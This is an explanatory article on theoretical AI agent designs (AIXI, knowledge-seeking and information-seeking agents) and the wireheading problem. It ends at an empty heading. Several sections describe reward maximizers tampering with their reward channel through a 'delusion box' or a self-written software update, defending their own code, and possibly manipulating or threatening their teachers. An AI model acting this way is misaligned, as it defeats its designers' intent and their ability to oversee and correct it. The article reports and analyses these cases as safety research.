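# Knowledge-seeking and value-learning agents as alternatives to reward maximization

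## Ideal agents, reward and the wireheading problem

Knowledge-seeking agents and value-learning agents are two theoretical designs for artificial intelligence that researchers have proposed since 2011 as alternatives to reward maximization. A reward maximizer chooses actions to maximize, over time, a number it receives from outside, called the reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, uses the reward to convey what the designer wants, for example by giving a high number for winning a game and a low one for losing it. But a capable enough agent may find it easier to take control of the reward than to do the task the reward is meant to measure. Most of the debate about this problem has concerned idealized agents that nobody can build, because researchers can work out exactly what a given objective would lead an ideal agent to do.

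### The agent and its notation

At each step, the agent takes an action, a, and the environment returns an observation, o, which includes a reward, r, here a number between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and packets sent over a network, and whose observations are camera and sensor data. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

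The agent does not know which environment it is in. It works with a stock of hypotheses, each written ν, and each hypothesis gives the probability of every observation after any history and action. Every hypothesis has a weight, w(ν), which is its current probability given the history. The average of all the hypotheses' predictions under these weights is the mixture, ξ:

ξ(o | h, a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o | h, a), summed over all hypotheses ν

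Suppose an agent starts with equal weights on two hypotheses about a lever, one that it pays out 90% of the time and the other that it pays out 10% of the time. The mixture then predicts a payout with probability 0.5. If the lever pays out, Bayes' rule moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and the predicted probability of a payout on the next pull rises to 0.82.

The utility function, u(h), assigns a value to a history, h. Reward is a special case in which u(h) equals the reward in the latest observation.

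The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. (The name joins AI to the Greek letter ξ.) Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and simpler ones start with more weight: a hypothesis whose shortest program is 10 bits long begins with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. AIXI chooses an action by looking ahead to the end of its life. For each action open to it now, it considers every observation that could follow, then the best action after each of those, and so on. It adds up the rewards along every branch, averages the totals using the mixture's probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. In a formula:

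V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [ r + V(hao) ]

The sum runs over all possible observations o, r is the reward contained in o, and hao is the history h with the new action and observation added. V is zero once the agent's fixed lifetime is over. After history h, AIXI chooses the action a that attains the maximum. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) writes this out as one long expression of alternating maxima and sums, and compares it to the minimax search of game-playing programs.

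AIXI's decision rule has no separate term for curiosity. AIXI explores when a plan that includes learning something has a higher expected reward than one that doesn't. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but with no way to determine when it has settled. Leike later proved that this holds only for approximations whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by some small margin. AIXI therefore serves as a reference point for what "maximizing expected reward under uncertainty" means when computing power is unlimited. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same starting weights, though others can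 get more reward in particular environments.

One can also replace AIXI's reward with a different utility function. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) assign a single utility to the history of an agent's whole lifetime, with the usual sum of rewards as one instance. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future can change the total only a little. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Their example is an agent that receives 1 − 1/t the first time it presses a button, at step t, and nothing for any later press. Never pressing earns nothing, but waiting one more step before the first press always earns slightly more, so no policy is optimal.

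### Wireheading

Leike writes, "Where this reward signal originates does not concern us here." Setting the question aside is sensible for the mathematics of learning. In any real machine, though, the signal comes from a sensor, a piece of software or a person with a button, and that source is part of the environment the agent acts on.

*Wireheading* means raising the measured reward by altering the signal or its source instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Hibbard (2011) writes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

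Wireheading differs from more ordinary reward failures. Ring and Orseau describe a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, but that soon settles into driving in circles. Its sensors and scoring work as built, and the fault lies in what the designer chose to score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "reward hacking" for both kinds of failure and "wireheading" only for cases in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. A better-chosen score would fix the circling robot, but no choice of score helps against an agent that can overwrite the score. The designer then has to keep the agent from controlling the signal, or give it an objective that controlling the signal does not serve.

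*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the problem with AIXI using a reward button. AIXI's programmers press the button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping that it will work out what they want. But AIXI looks for the plan with the most reward, and taking control of the button yields more than any plan that depends on pleasing the programmers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more modern example, in which a machine receives wireless software updates from its manufacturer and finds that it can design its own update to make its reward function always return the maximum. Humans can see that this would raise the reward, and the paper argues that there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximize reward could not come to see it too.

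Hutter was less sure. In a list of questions about how AIXI would behave if released into society, he answered "likely no" to whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system, because a drugged agent would soon die and so collect little reward in the long run. He did expect that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. In the entry on drugs, he referred readers to a paper from the year before in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had come to a different conclusion.

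### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) represents wireheading with a single imaginary device, the delusion box, instead of buttons and drugs. The box lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

The device splits the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. Each action now consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a short program, which goes to the box. The inner environment responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At the start the program leaves everything unchanged, so the agent sees the world as it is. If the agent sends a program that sets the reward to 1 regardless of the input, it will read a reward of 1 at every step from then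 on.

The agent is not told any of this. It has to discover that part of what it does changes what it sees, just as it would discover any other fact about its surroundings. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the box's existence as high a probability as their argument requires.

They then work out which of four agents would use the box. The agents have the same planning rule and differ only in their utility function and in how they weigh the future.

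The *reward maximizer* is the simplest. Let P(box) be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box yields 1 per step if the box is real. If it isn't, the agent gets at worst nothing, so

value with the box ≥ P(box) · 1

Leaving it alone yields r̄ if the box is real. If it isn't, the agent might at best be earning the full reward of 1 anyway, so

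value without the box ≤ P(box) · r̄ + (1 − P(box)) · 1

The agent will certainly use the box once the first quantity is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in P(box) gives P(box) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(box) > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of r̄ = 0.5 from honest work will therefore turn to the box by the time it is two-thirds (1/1.5) sure that the box exists. At r̄ = 0.9, the figure is about 91%. Higher rewards for honest work delay the switch, but as long as r̄ is below 1, the agent will switch at some level of confidence. The bound is cautious because it assumes the worst about using the box and the best about not using it. If honest work earned a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box existed, the agent would switch once it was more than half sure.

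The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations first show that it has reached its goal, and 0 at every other time. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so the agent prefers to get there quickly. It judges success only by a string of observations, and the box can produce the shortest string that counts. Suppose that string is 3 observations long and that actually reaching the goal would take 10 steps. Using the box has an expected value of at least P(box) · 2⁻³, and the real route at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P(box) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. The further away the real goal is, the less confident the agent needs to be in the box. The argument fails only when the real route is as short as the fake one.

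The *prediction-seeking agent* gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It also ends up using the box, though it might look safer because an agent has to understand the world to predict it well. A Bayesian predictor makes roughly −log w(ν) errors before it learns hypothesis ν, so improbable, complicated hypotheses take more errors to learn. The class of all worlds with a box has more weight than the true environment, which is only one of its members, so the agent becomes convinced that there is a box before it has finished learning what lies behind it. It can then stop learning, since observing the inner environment could only lead to more errors. It programs the box to emit a predictable sequence, and from then on it is right every time and never sees the inner environment again.

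According to Ring and Orseau, the fourth agent, a knowledge-seeker, is the only one that does not settle into using the box.

Hutter's objection about death loses most of its force for the reward maximizer. A human addict's judgement and health deteriorate, but this agent has to alter only one number in its observations and can leave the rest unchanged, so it can reason and watch for danger as well as before. Ring and Orseau pursue this by letting the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the agent can turn only into a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. An optimal reward maximizer with its box switched on then gets 1 for as long as its code is intact and 0 afterwards, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. The threat of death gives it a reason to defend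 itself while using the box, but not to avoid the box. The other two agents are more vulnerable because they have to replace the observations themselves, and so can no longer see what is happening around them. A goal-seeker might first look for somewhere safe, or might give up on the box if it can't find such a place.

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Hibbard likewise says that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. He also points out that they do not depend on anything peculiar to AIXI. They apply to any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so replacing AIXI's hypotheses with more modest ones does not avoid their conclusions.

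The weakest point in the argument is probably the assumption that the agent has explored enough to find the box. Hibbard assumes that exploring can bring P(box) as close to 1 as one likes, but nothing requires an agent of this type to explore. In *AIXIjs*, a thesis that implements small approximations of these agents in a web browser, Aslanides (2017) gave one agent a prior on which the squares next to it were very likely traps. The agent lost 1 point per step by waiting and would have lost 5 per step forever in a trap, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run, although the grid contained no traps. An agent with similarly unlucky beliefs might never learn about a delusion box. This is a real gap in the argument, but it doesn't help a designer much, because such an agent doesn't do its job either.

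Aslanides also built a case in which the agent does find the shortcut. The agent moves around a maze looking for a dispenser, which pays 100 points in the thesis's standard set-up. One tile in the maze changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number JavaScript can safely store, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the tile comes within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. After that it does nothing useful, because every action looks equally good. Aslanides designed the demonstration to produce this result, so it is not evidence of how often real systems would meet such a shortcut. It does show that an agent can behave this way without unlimited computing power, as long as it plans to maximize reward and has a shortcut within reach.

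### What an agent maximizes and what trains it

All the agents discussed so far compute their objective. They evaluate a formula that contains the term r, and they choose an action because the formula gives it the highest value. Objectives also enter machine learning in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the first because people use the word "reward" for both.

When engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, a program scores the network's behaviour, and an optimization procedure adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The network need not receive the score as an input, and it may not predict the score or choose actions based on that prediction. After training, there may be no score at all, and the network still behaves according to its adjusted parameters. Leike makes a related distinction between methods that learn a model of the environment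 and use it to plan, as AIXI does, and methods that learn a policy directly. Most algorithms in practical use when he was writing learned a policy directly.

Reward can lead to wireheading either as a planner's objective or as a training signal. In the maze, the planner went for the tile the first time it came into range, because it could compute what would happen there. A network that learns purely by trial and error has to land on the tile at least once before the enormous score can have any effect. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour led there, whether or not anything inside the network represents reward.

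It is unclear whether today's large language models count as reward maximizers. Wyeth and Hutter note that frontier systems are trained mainly by next-token prediction, in which a network learns to continue text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning implicitly make decisions the way AIXI does explicitly. Ring and Orseau's argument applies to a trained network only to the extent that training has produced something that plans for reward. A simpler worry is that training will reinforce tampering whenever tampering scores well, which could happen even if the network does not plan for reward.

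For the planner, at least, the trouble comes from the term r, a value that the agent reads from a channel it may be able to reach. The two alternatives replace r and leave the rest of the rule almost unchanged. The first replaces it with knowledge, so that the agent maximizes what it learns about its environment. The second replaces it with a utility function that the agent itself applies to possible futures. The agent may have that function from the start, or it may be uncertain which function is right and have to learn it, as in the design that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 alongside a separate argument against reinforcement learning.

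## How a knowledge-seeking agent chooses its actions

A knowledge-seeking agent plans by the same rule as AIXI, except that a utility u, which the agent computes for itself from the history, takes the place of the reward r:

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [ u(hao) + V(hao) ]

The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how u measures knowledge. The three main proposals agree in deterministic environments but differ greatly in stochastic ones.

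### An agent without a teacher

Wireheading was one reason to want such an agent, and AIXI's dependence on outside rewards was another. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because its rewards have to come from some "teacher" who defines the tasks. In the journal version, Orseau (2014) added that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible, so nobody has to score its behaviour.

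Orseau placed the knowledge-seeking agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI builds. Solomonoff induction weighs every computable explanation of a stream of data, favours the simpler ones, and predicts what comes next, but it never acts. AIXI adds actions and chooses them to gain reward. The knowledge-seeking agent also acts, but it has no reward and chooses its actions only to learn more about its environment.

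Dropping the reward also removes the conflict between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent knows that one lever gives a reward 60% of the time and has never tried a second lever. A reward maximizer has to choose between exploiting the lever it knows and exploring the other, which might be better or worse. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this trade-off, because its goal is to learn, and trying the new lever serves that goal directly. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau put this as "exploration is exploitation" and said that the design unifies epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (choosing effective means to one's ends).

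A knowledge-seeking agent still has to plan what to investigate first and whether a distant source of information is worth the time it takes to reach. It avoids the conflict between exploring and earning reward only because it has no other task to neglect, so the conflict returns when a designer wants both knowledge and reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes BayesExp, a hybrid agent designed by Tor Lattimore that uses a threshold to choose between the two. At each decision, BayesExp computes how much information it could expect to gain. If the amount exceeds the threshold, it seeks information for a number of steps; otherwise it takes one step towards reward and checks again. The threshold falls over time on a schedule the designer must choose.

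### Three utility functions

Orseau's original agents come in two versions, called Square and Shannon. Both get more utility from a history the less probable it was:

Square: u(h) = −ξ(h)

Shannon: u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

Here ξ(h) is the probability that the mixture assigns to all the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The past is fixed when the agent compares possible next actions, so only the probability of the next observation matters for a single step. *AIXIjs* defines both utilities in terms of that probability, and the examples below do the same.

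The Square agent's utility can never rise above zero, while the Shannon agent's has no upper limit. An observation with probability 1/2 is worth −0.5 to Square and 1 bit to Shannon. At probability 1/1,024, the values are about −0.001 and 10 bits. At one in a million, Square's utility hardly changes, while Shannon's doubles to about 20 bits.

The names come from what each agent expects to get from an action. Averaging over the possible observations gives

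Square: −Σ ξ(o)²

Shannon: −Σ ξ(o) · log₂ ξ(o)

The Shannon expression is the entropy of the next observation. Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty, and it is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely outcomes. The Square expression also rises as the probabilities spread out, so both agents count as entropy-seeking.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the third agent, KL, which is information-seeking. Its utility is the information gain from an observation:

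KL: u = Ent(w before the observation) − Ent(w after it)

This entropy is calculated from the agent's weights on the hypotheses, not from the probabilities of observations. If an agent starts with eight equally likely hypotheses and an observation leaves two equally likely ones, its uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, an information gain of 2 bits.

The expected gain from an action turns out to be a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which give the agent its name:

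expected gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ), where KL(ν ‖ ξ) = Σ ν(o) · log₂ [ ν(o) / ξ(o) ]

The divergence measures how far one hypothesis's predictions lie from the mixture's. If all the hypotheses make the same prediction, it is zero for each of them and the action can teach nothing. Expanding the logarithm makes the comparison with Shannon easier:

expected gain = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν)

The Shannon agent maximizes the first term alone. The KL agent subtracts from that term the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is the part of its uncertainty that learning can remove.

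### Worlds without chance

A hypothesis is deterministic if it gives every observation a probability of either 0 or 1. When all the hypotheses are deterministic, each has zero entropy, so the subtracted term is zero. The Shannon and KL agents then agree on the value of every next action. Such an agent can be unsure what it will see only because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

An agent might have four equally likely deterministic hypotheses and a choice of three actions. The first action leads to a different observation under each hypothesis, so the observation will identify the true one. The second narrows the four hypotheses to two, and the third leads to the same observation under all four. Shannon and KL agents value the actions at 2 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits. A Square agent values them at −0.25, −0.5 and −1, so it ranks them in the same order.

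Square and Shannon sometimes choose different tests. Suppose there are 64 equally likely hypotheses. One test splits them into two groups of 32. In another, 48 of them predict the same result and the remaining 16 each predict a unique result. Shannon values the even split at 1 bit and the lopsided test at about 1.81 bits, so it picks the lopsided test. Square values them at −0.5 and about −0.57, so it picks the even split. They differ because Shannon puts more weight on the small chance of a very revealing result. The agent learns something from either test, which in deterministic worlds is enough for both agents to count as genuine knowledge-seekers.

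### Worlds with chance

Most interesting environments are partly random, so an improbable observation may not teach the agent anything. Suppose the agent can open a door or look at a tile. It has two equally likely hypotheses, that opening the door produces a signal 90% of the time or that it does so 10% of the time. Under both hypotheses, the tile shows one of eight symbols at random.

For the door, the mixture gives the signal a probability of 0.5, so the next observation has 1 bit of entropy. If the agent knew which hypothesis was true, the signal's probability would be 0.9 or 0.1, and the entropy would be about 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, about 0.53 bits. For the tile, the entropy is 3 bits, but it would still be 3 bits even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, so the expected information gain is zero.

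| Agent | Value of the door | Value of the tile | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.5 | −0.125 | Tile |
| Shannon | 1 bit | 3 bits | Tile |
| KL | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | Door |

Repeating the choice makes the entropy-seekers' problem worse. The tile is still worth 3 bits to the Shannon agent on the thousandth look, while the door's value falls as the agent learns about it. That value never drops below 0.47 bits, because the signal is random. Without a tile, an entropy-seeker would therefore keep opening the door long after learning how often the signal appears.

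The KL agent's incentive to open the door does run out. If the first opening produces a signal, the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1, and a second opening has an expected gain of about 0.21 bits. All the openings together can yield at most 1 bit on average, because the agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty. To plan properly, the agent must therefore calculate how its beliefs would change along each branch. If it valued two openings at 0.53 bits each, it would overestimate their combined gain by about 0.32 bits.

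A single observation can also leave the agent less certain than before. If the second opening produces no signal, the weights return to 0.5 each and the information gain is −0.53 bits. The mixture gives this result a probability of only 0.18. The more likely result, another signal, has a gain of 0.37 bits, so the average gain is positive. The expected gain can never be negative, so the KL agent has no reason to avoid an experiment merely because the result might leave it less certain.

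To illustrate the noise problem, Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare forever at a television tuned to no channel, and that this could well be called self-delusion. The Shannon agent would get 100 bits per frame from a screen of just 100 random black or white dots, but only 10 bits, once, from an experiment that identified the true theory among about a thousand equally likely ones. Wyeth and Hutter describe the motive of the Square and Shannon agents as an intrinsic desire for surprise, which seems right, but surprise is a good guide to knowledge only when all of it comes from the agent's ignorance.

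The KL agent was built to avoid this problem, and Orseau and colleagues report that it does not treat noise as information. Orseau also expected it to do better in deterministic worlds, by leaving one source of information for a while to explore elsewhere and coming back later. This is compatible with the equality between Shannon and KL above, which requires every hypothesis to be deterministic, because the 2013 agent also considers random hypotheses even when its world is not random.

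The correction requires more computation. An agent can calculate the Shannon utility from just the probability of what it observed, but to calculate the information gain it must work out the entropy of its weights over all the hypotheses, at every step of every future it simulates. In the *AIXIjs* implementation, planning time grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses for a reward maximizer and with the square of that number for the KL agent.

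### Worlds that may end

Even without noise, an entropy-seeker can go wrong because AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may stop producing output. The probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can then add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the environment ends.

Leike and Hutter construct a small case in which this misleads the agent. The agent has two equally likely hypotheses, two actions, α and β, and two possible observations, 0 and 1. It cares about only one step. After α, it has a 10% chance of receiving an observation, which is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. After β, both hypotheses give a 50% chance of a 0 and a 50% chance that the environment ends. The agent can learn which hypothesis is true only by taking α.

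The mixture gives each observation after α a probability of 0.05, and the single possible observation after β a probability of 0.5. Putting these into the entropy formula gives

α: −2 · 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.432

β: −0.5 · log₂ 0.5 = 0.5

The entropy-seeker chooses β and learns nothing. β's score in the formula comes from uncertainty about whether there will be an observation, although there is no uncertainty about which observation it would be.

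The remedy is to normalize the mixture by dividing the probabilities of the possible observations by their total, so that they add up to 1. After α, each observation then has probability 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. After β, observation 0 has probability 1 and the entropy is 0, so the agent chooses α. Leike and Hutter note that the normalized mixture predicts just as well as the original, and they use it to define the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents.

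Because of normalizing, the entropy-seeker ignores the chance that an action will end the environment. In the example, α ends the environment 90% of the time and β 50% of the time. This difference doesn't matter to an agent with one step left. An entropy-seeker with a long future would have reason to consider it, but in its normalized mixture the next observation is certain to arrive.

### Experiments in a small maze

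*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares approximations of the three agents in a maze on a 10×10 grid. Each agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It observes only its reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time. This tile looks like any other empty tile, so the agent can recognize it only by receiving a reward there.

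The agents could not search every possible future to the end of their lives, so before each move the program sampled 600 futures, each six steps long, and concentrated on the more promising ones. The researchers averaged results over 50 runs for each agent and scored the knowledge-seekers by the share of reachable tiles they had visited. The agents shared all their code except the utility function.

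They tested each agent with two sets of hypotheses. In the *location model*, the agent already knows the layout of the maze and how often the dispenser gives a reward. It is unsure only where the dispenser is, which gives at most 100 hypotheses, one per tile. In the *tile model*, which the paper calls the Dirichlet model after the probability distribution it uses, the agent doesn't know the layout either. It holds separate beliefs about each tile and treats the tiles as independent, because listing every possible maze would be impractical. Even a 6×6 grid with just two kinds of tile has about 70 billion layouts.

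*AIXIjs* gives the share of the maze that each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The KL agent came first under both models, but the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of agent. With the location model, all three agents stop exploring on purpose once they find the dispenser, because a single payout proves where it is and they have nothing else to learn. The entropy-seekers then stay on the dispenser because its payouts, which have about 0.8 bits of entropy per step, are the only random thing left in the maze. The KL agent expects no information from any action, so it values all actions equally and wanders at random.

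That wandering takes it over some new tiles and accounts for at least part of its lead. The 11-point lead is also small compared with the variation between runs, which depends heavily on how early an agent happens to find the dispenser. The location model's results are therefore only weak evidence that information-seeking improves exploration.

The tile model is a better test because the agent learns nothing about unvisited tiles from finding the dispenser, and the KL agent keeps exploring. On average it had seen over 90% of the maze after 100 steps. In one run that Aslanides illustrates, it reached the dispenser at step 72, moved on, and had covered every reachable tile well before step 200. Even then it could learn a little by revisiting tiles, since one visit without a payout doesn't prove that a tile is empty.

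Shannon's low score in the tile model probably comes more from the planner than from the objective. The search program needs the range of possible utilities to balance promising branches against neglected ones. Square's utilities lie between −1 and 0, and the agent's initial uncertainty gives KL's a usable upper bound. Shannon's have no upper bound, so the programmer has to guess one. If the guess is too low, the agent pursues ever less likely events, such as a payout from a tile it has already found empty many times. If the guess is too high, all the branches look about equally good, and the search has little basis for choosing among them.

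Another experiment isolated the attraction to noise by placing a tile that produced random observations next to the agent's starting position. The tile had so many possible observations that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find in the maze. The Square and Shannon agents watched the tile instead of exploring, while the KL agent explored as usual. The tile was designed to trap a particular kind of agent, as was the wireheading tile in the same thesis.

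With the location model, the entropy-seekers collected more reward than the reward maximizer did. They could be expected to collect some, because the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward. But a reward maximizer with the same hypotheses and starting weights should do at least as well on average if it plans correctly. Aslanides considered whether the search program found entropy more easily than reward, but giving the reward maximizer 2,000 samples instead of 600 made little difference. He also thought a bug unlikely, since the agents differed in a single line of code, and he left the result unexplained. Whatever the cause, the planner did not closely approximate ideal planning, so the exact scores are less reliable than the broad pattern.

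The two accounts of the experiments also differ on how well the reward maximizer did. According to the thesis, it earned considerably less under the tile model than under the location model, because it had more to learn. Aslanides and colleagues report in the published paper that it did significantly better under the tile model, because it explored more and got stuck less often. In both accounts, it explored more when it had more to be uncertain about.

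*AIXIjs* presents knowledge as an objective quantity, unlike an arbitrary reward, but only once someone has chosen the hypotheses and their starting weights. If the designer leaves a possibility out of the hypotheses, the agent has no reason to investigate it. In the location model, an agent could see two-thirds of the maze and have nothing left to learn by its own measure.

An agent that considers every computable environment will never be certain which one it is in. For instance, it can't rule out that green emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday. Once Tuesday has passed, it still can't rule out the same change at a later date.

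## Why knowledge is harder to fake than reward

Ring and Orseau gave their knowledge-seeking agent the same delusion box as the other three agents, and argued that it would mostly leave the box alone. Two years later, Orseau explained why to Muehlhauser. An agent can easily fake a reward, but it cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. For example, an agent that programs the box to show it a forged letter learns nothing from reading the letter.

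### Ring and Orseau's argument

The agent in their paper is a Square agent, with utility −ξ(h), which measures only how much the agent will know a fixed number of steps from now. Because its hypotheses are all deterministic programs, ξ(h) is the total starting weight of the hypotheses that fit the history h. The agent therefore raises its utility by ruling hypotheses out.

Suppose that the hypotheses in which a box exists have a combined starting weight of 1/8, and that the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. If the agent programs the box from the start to emit a fixed sequence, every hypothesis with a box predicts that sequence, so the agent can't rule any of them out. ξ(h) then never falls below 1/8, and the utility never rises above −0.125. If the agent leaves the box alone, observations from the inner environment can eliminate hypotheses until ξ(h) approaches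 2⁻²⁰, which is a utility of about −0.000001. The knowledge-seeker therefore gains by finding out which of the environments with a box it is in, while a prediction-seeker only needs to know that it is in one of them.

Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 4 only that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". By "optimal" they mean an agent that already knows its environment and so predicts the results of its actions perfectly. It still scores histories with ξ, like a scientist who knows the answer and picks the experiments that would best convince someone who doesn't. They expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

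The word "consistently" matters too, because an agent that has never used the box may not know how it works, and trying it out is a legitimate experiment. The argument also has a less obvious loophole, which Ring and Orseau do not discuss. Their agent considers only what it will know m steps from now, and that date moves forward with every step. Suppose m is 100, and ten observations of the inner environment would settle everything the agent is unsure about. It can spend the current step in the box and still plan to make its ten observations in time. The same is true at the next step, so if it breaks ties in favour of the box, it can put off observing forever. The loophole exists only when the agent has little left to learn, and it closes if the agent has a fixed lifetime, because the agent eventually has no spare steps left.

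*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions to the argument: the agent must not already be able to predict the inner environment, and the box's programs must not be able to generate all observations at random with equal probability. Ring and Orseau's box meets the second condition because its program turns each incoming observation into one definite output. But if the box had a source of random numbers, the agent could use it to produce noise at will, like an untuned television, and a Square or Shannon agent would have a strong reason to do so.

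In worlds that can rewrite the agent's code, a reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves like an agent that only wants to survive. According to Ring and Orseau's Statement 7, the knowledge-seeker does not. They argue this using a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent has to stay intact to get utility, but staying intact doesn't guarantee that any of its predictions will be wrong, so it still has to interact with the world. They expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeker somewhat more timid, however.

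### A stronger argument for the information-seeking agent

The KL agent did not exist when Ring and Orseau wrote their paper. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, supports a more general argument for it. This argument appears in neither their paper nor Orseau's interview, so what follows is a reconstruction of why Orseau's explanation should hold.

The KL agent's expected information gain from an observation is the same quantity that information theorists call mutual information, written I. It measures how much, on average, one thing tells you about another. Let W be the true hypothesis, X the observation that the inner environment sends, and Y what comes out of the box. The inequality is

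I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

The agent wrote the box's program, so if it had X, also seeing Y would tell it nothing more about W. X and Y together are therefore only as informative about W as X alone. Y alone can't be more informative than the two together, so it can't be more informative than X. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the inequality also covers random transformations, so adding a random-number generator to the box doesn't help.

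The earlier example of the door, which produces a signal either 90% or 10% of the time, shows how this works if the agent can also choose a program for the box:

| Program in the box | Entropy of the observation | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the result unchanged | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Swap "signal" and "no signal" | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Always report a signal | 0 bits | 0 bits |
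| Reverse the result a quarter of the time, at random | 1 bit | 0.12 bits |
| Replace the result with one of eight random symbols | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Report the result and add one of eight random symbols | 4 bits | 0.53 bits |

No program gives the KL agent more than the 0.53 bits it would get without the box. The Shannon agent can raise its utility from 1 bit to 4, but only with a program that adds randomness. A deterministic program can merge different observations into one but can't split one observation into several, so it never raises the entropy. So Statement 4 can hold for an entropy-seeker with Ring and Orseau's box but fail with a slightly different box.

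Reward has no such ceiling. Whatever X is, the box can turn it into an observation that contains a reward of 1.

The argument extends from one observation to a whole lifetime. For any plan that uses the box, the agent could instead leave the box alone, run the same programs itself on what it sees, and then act just as it would have acted with the box. It would learn everything it would have learned with the box, and possibly more. So the best plan without the box is always at least as good as the best plan with it.

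This depends on three assumptions. The agent must already know how the box works, because otherwise it could learn something by using it. The agent must be able to run the programs itself. And the inner environment must not respond to what the agent does with the box, which Ring and Orseau also assume. They mention worlds that would modify an agent unless it used the box, and say that an agent that values survival would use it in those worlds. A KL agent probably would too, if it expected to learn more by staying intact.

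Even with these assumptions, the inequality shows only that the agent has nothing to gain from the box, not that it will avoid using it. The agent loses nothing by swapping "signal" and "no signal", and once it has nothing left to learn, it also loses nothing by blinding itself. If the small maze had contained a delusion box, the KL agent might have used it while wandering at random.

The inequality also has a version for individual objects, which matters because agents like AIXI measure simplicity by program length. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that deterministic processing can increase the information one object contains about another by at most a constant. Randomized processing can increase it further only with negligible probability.

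### What the theorems cover

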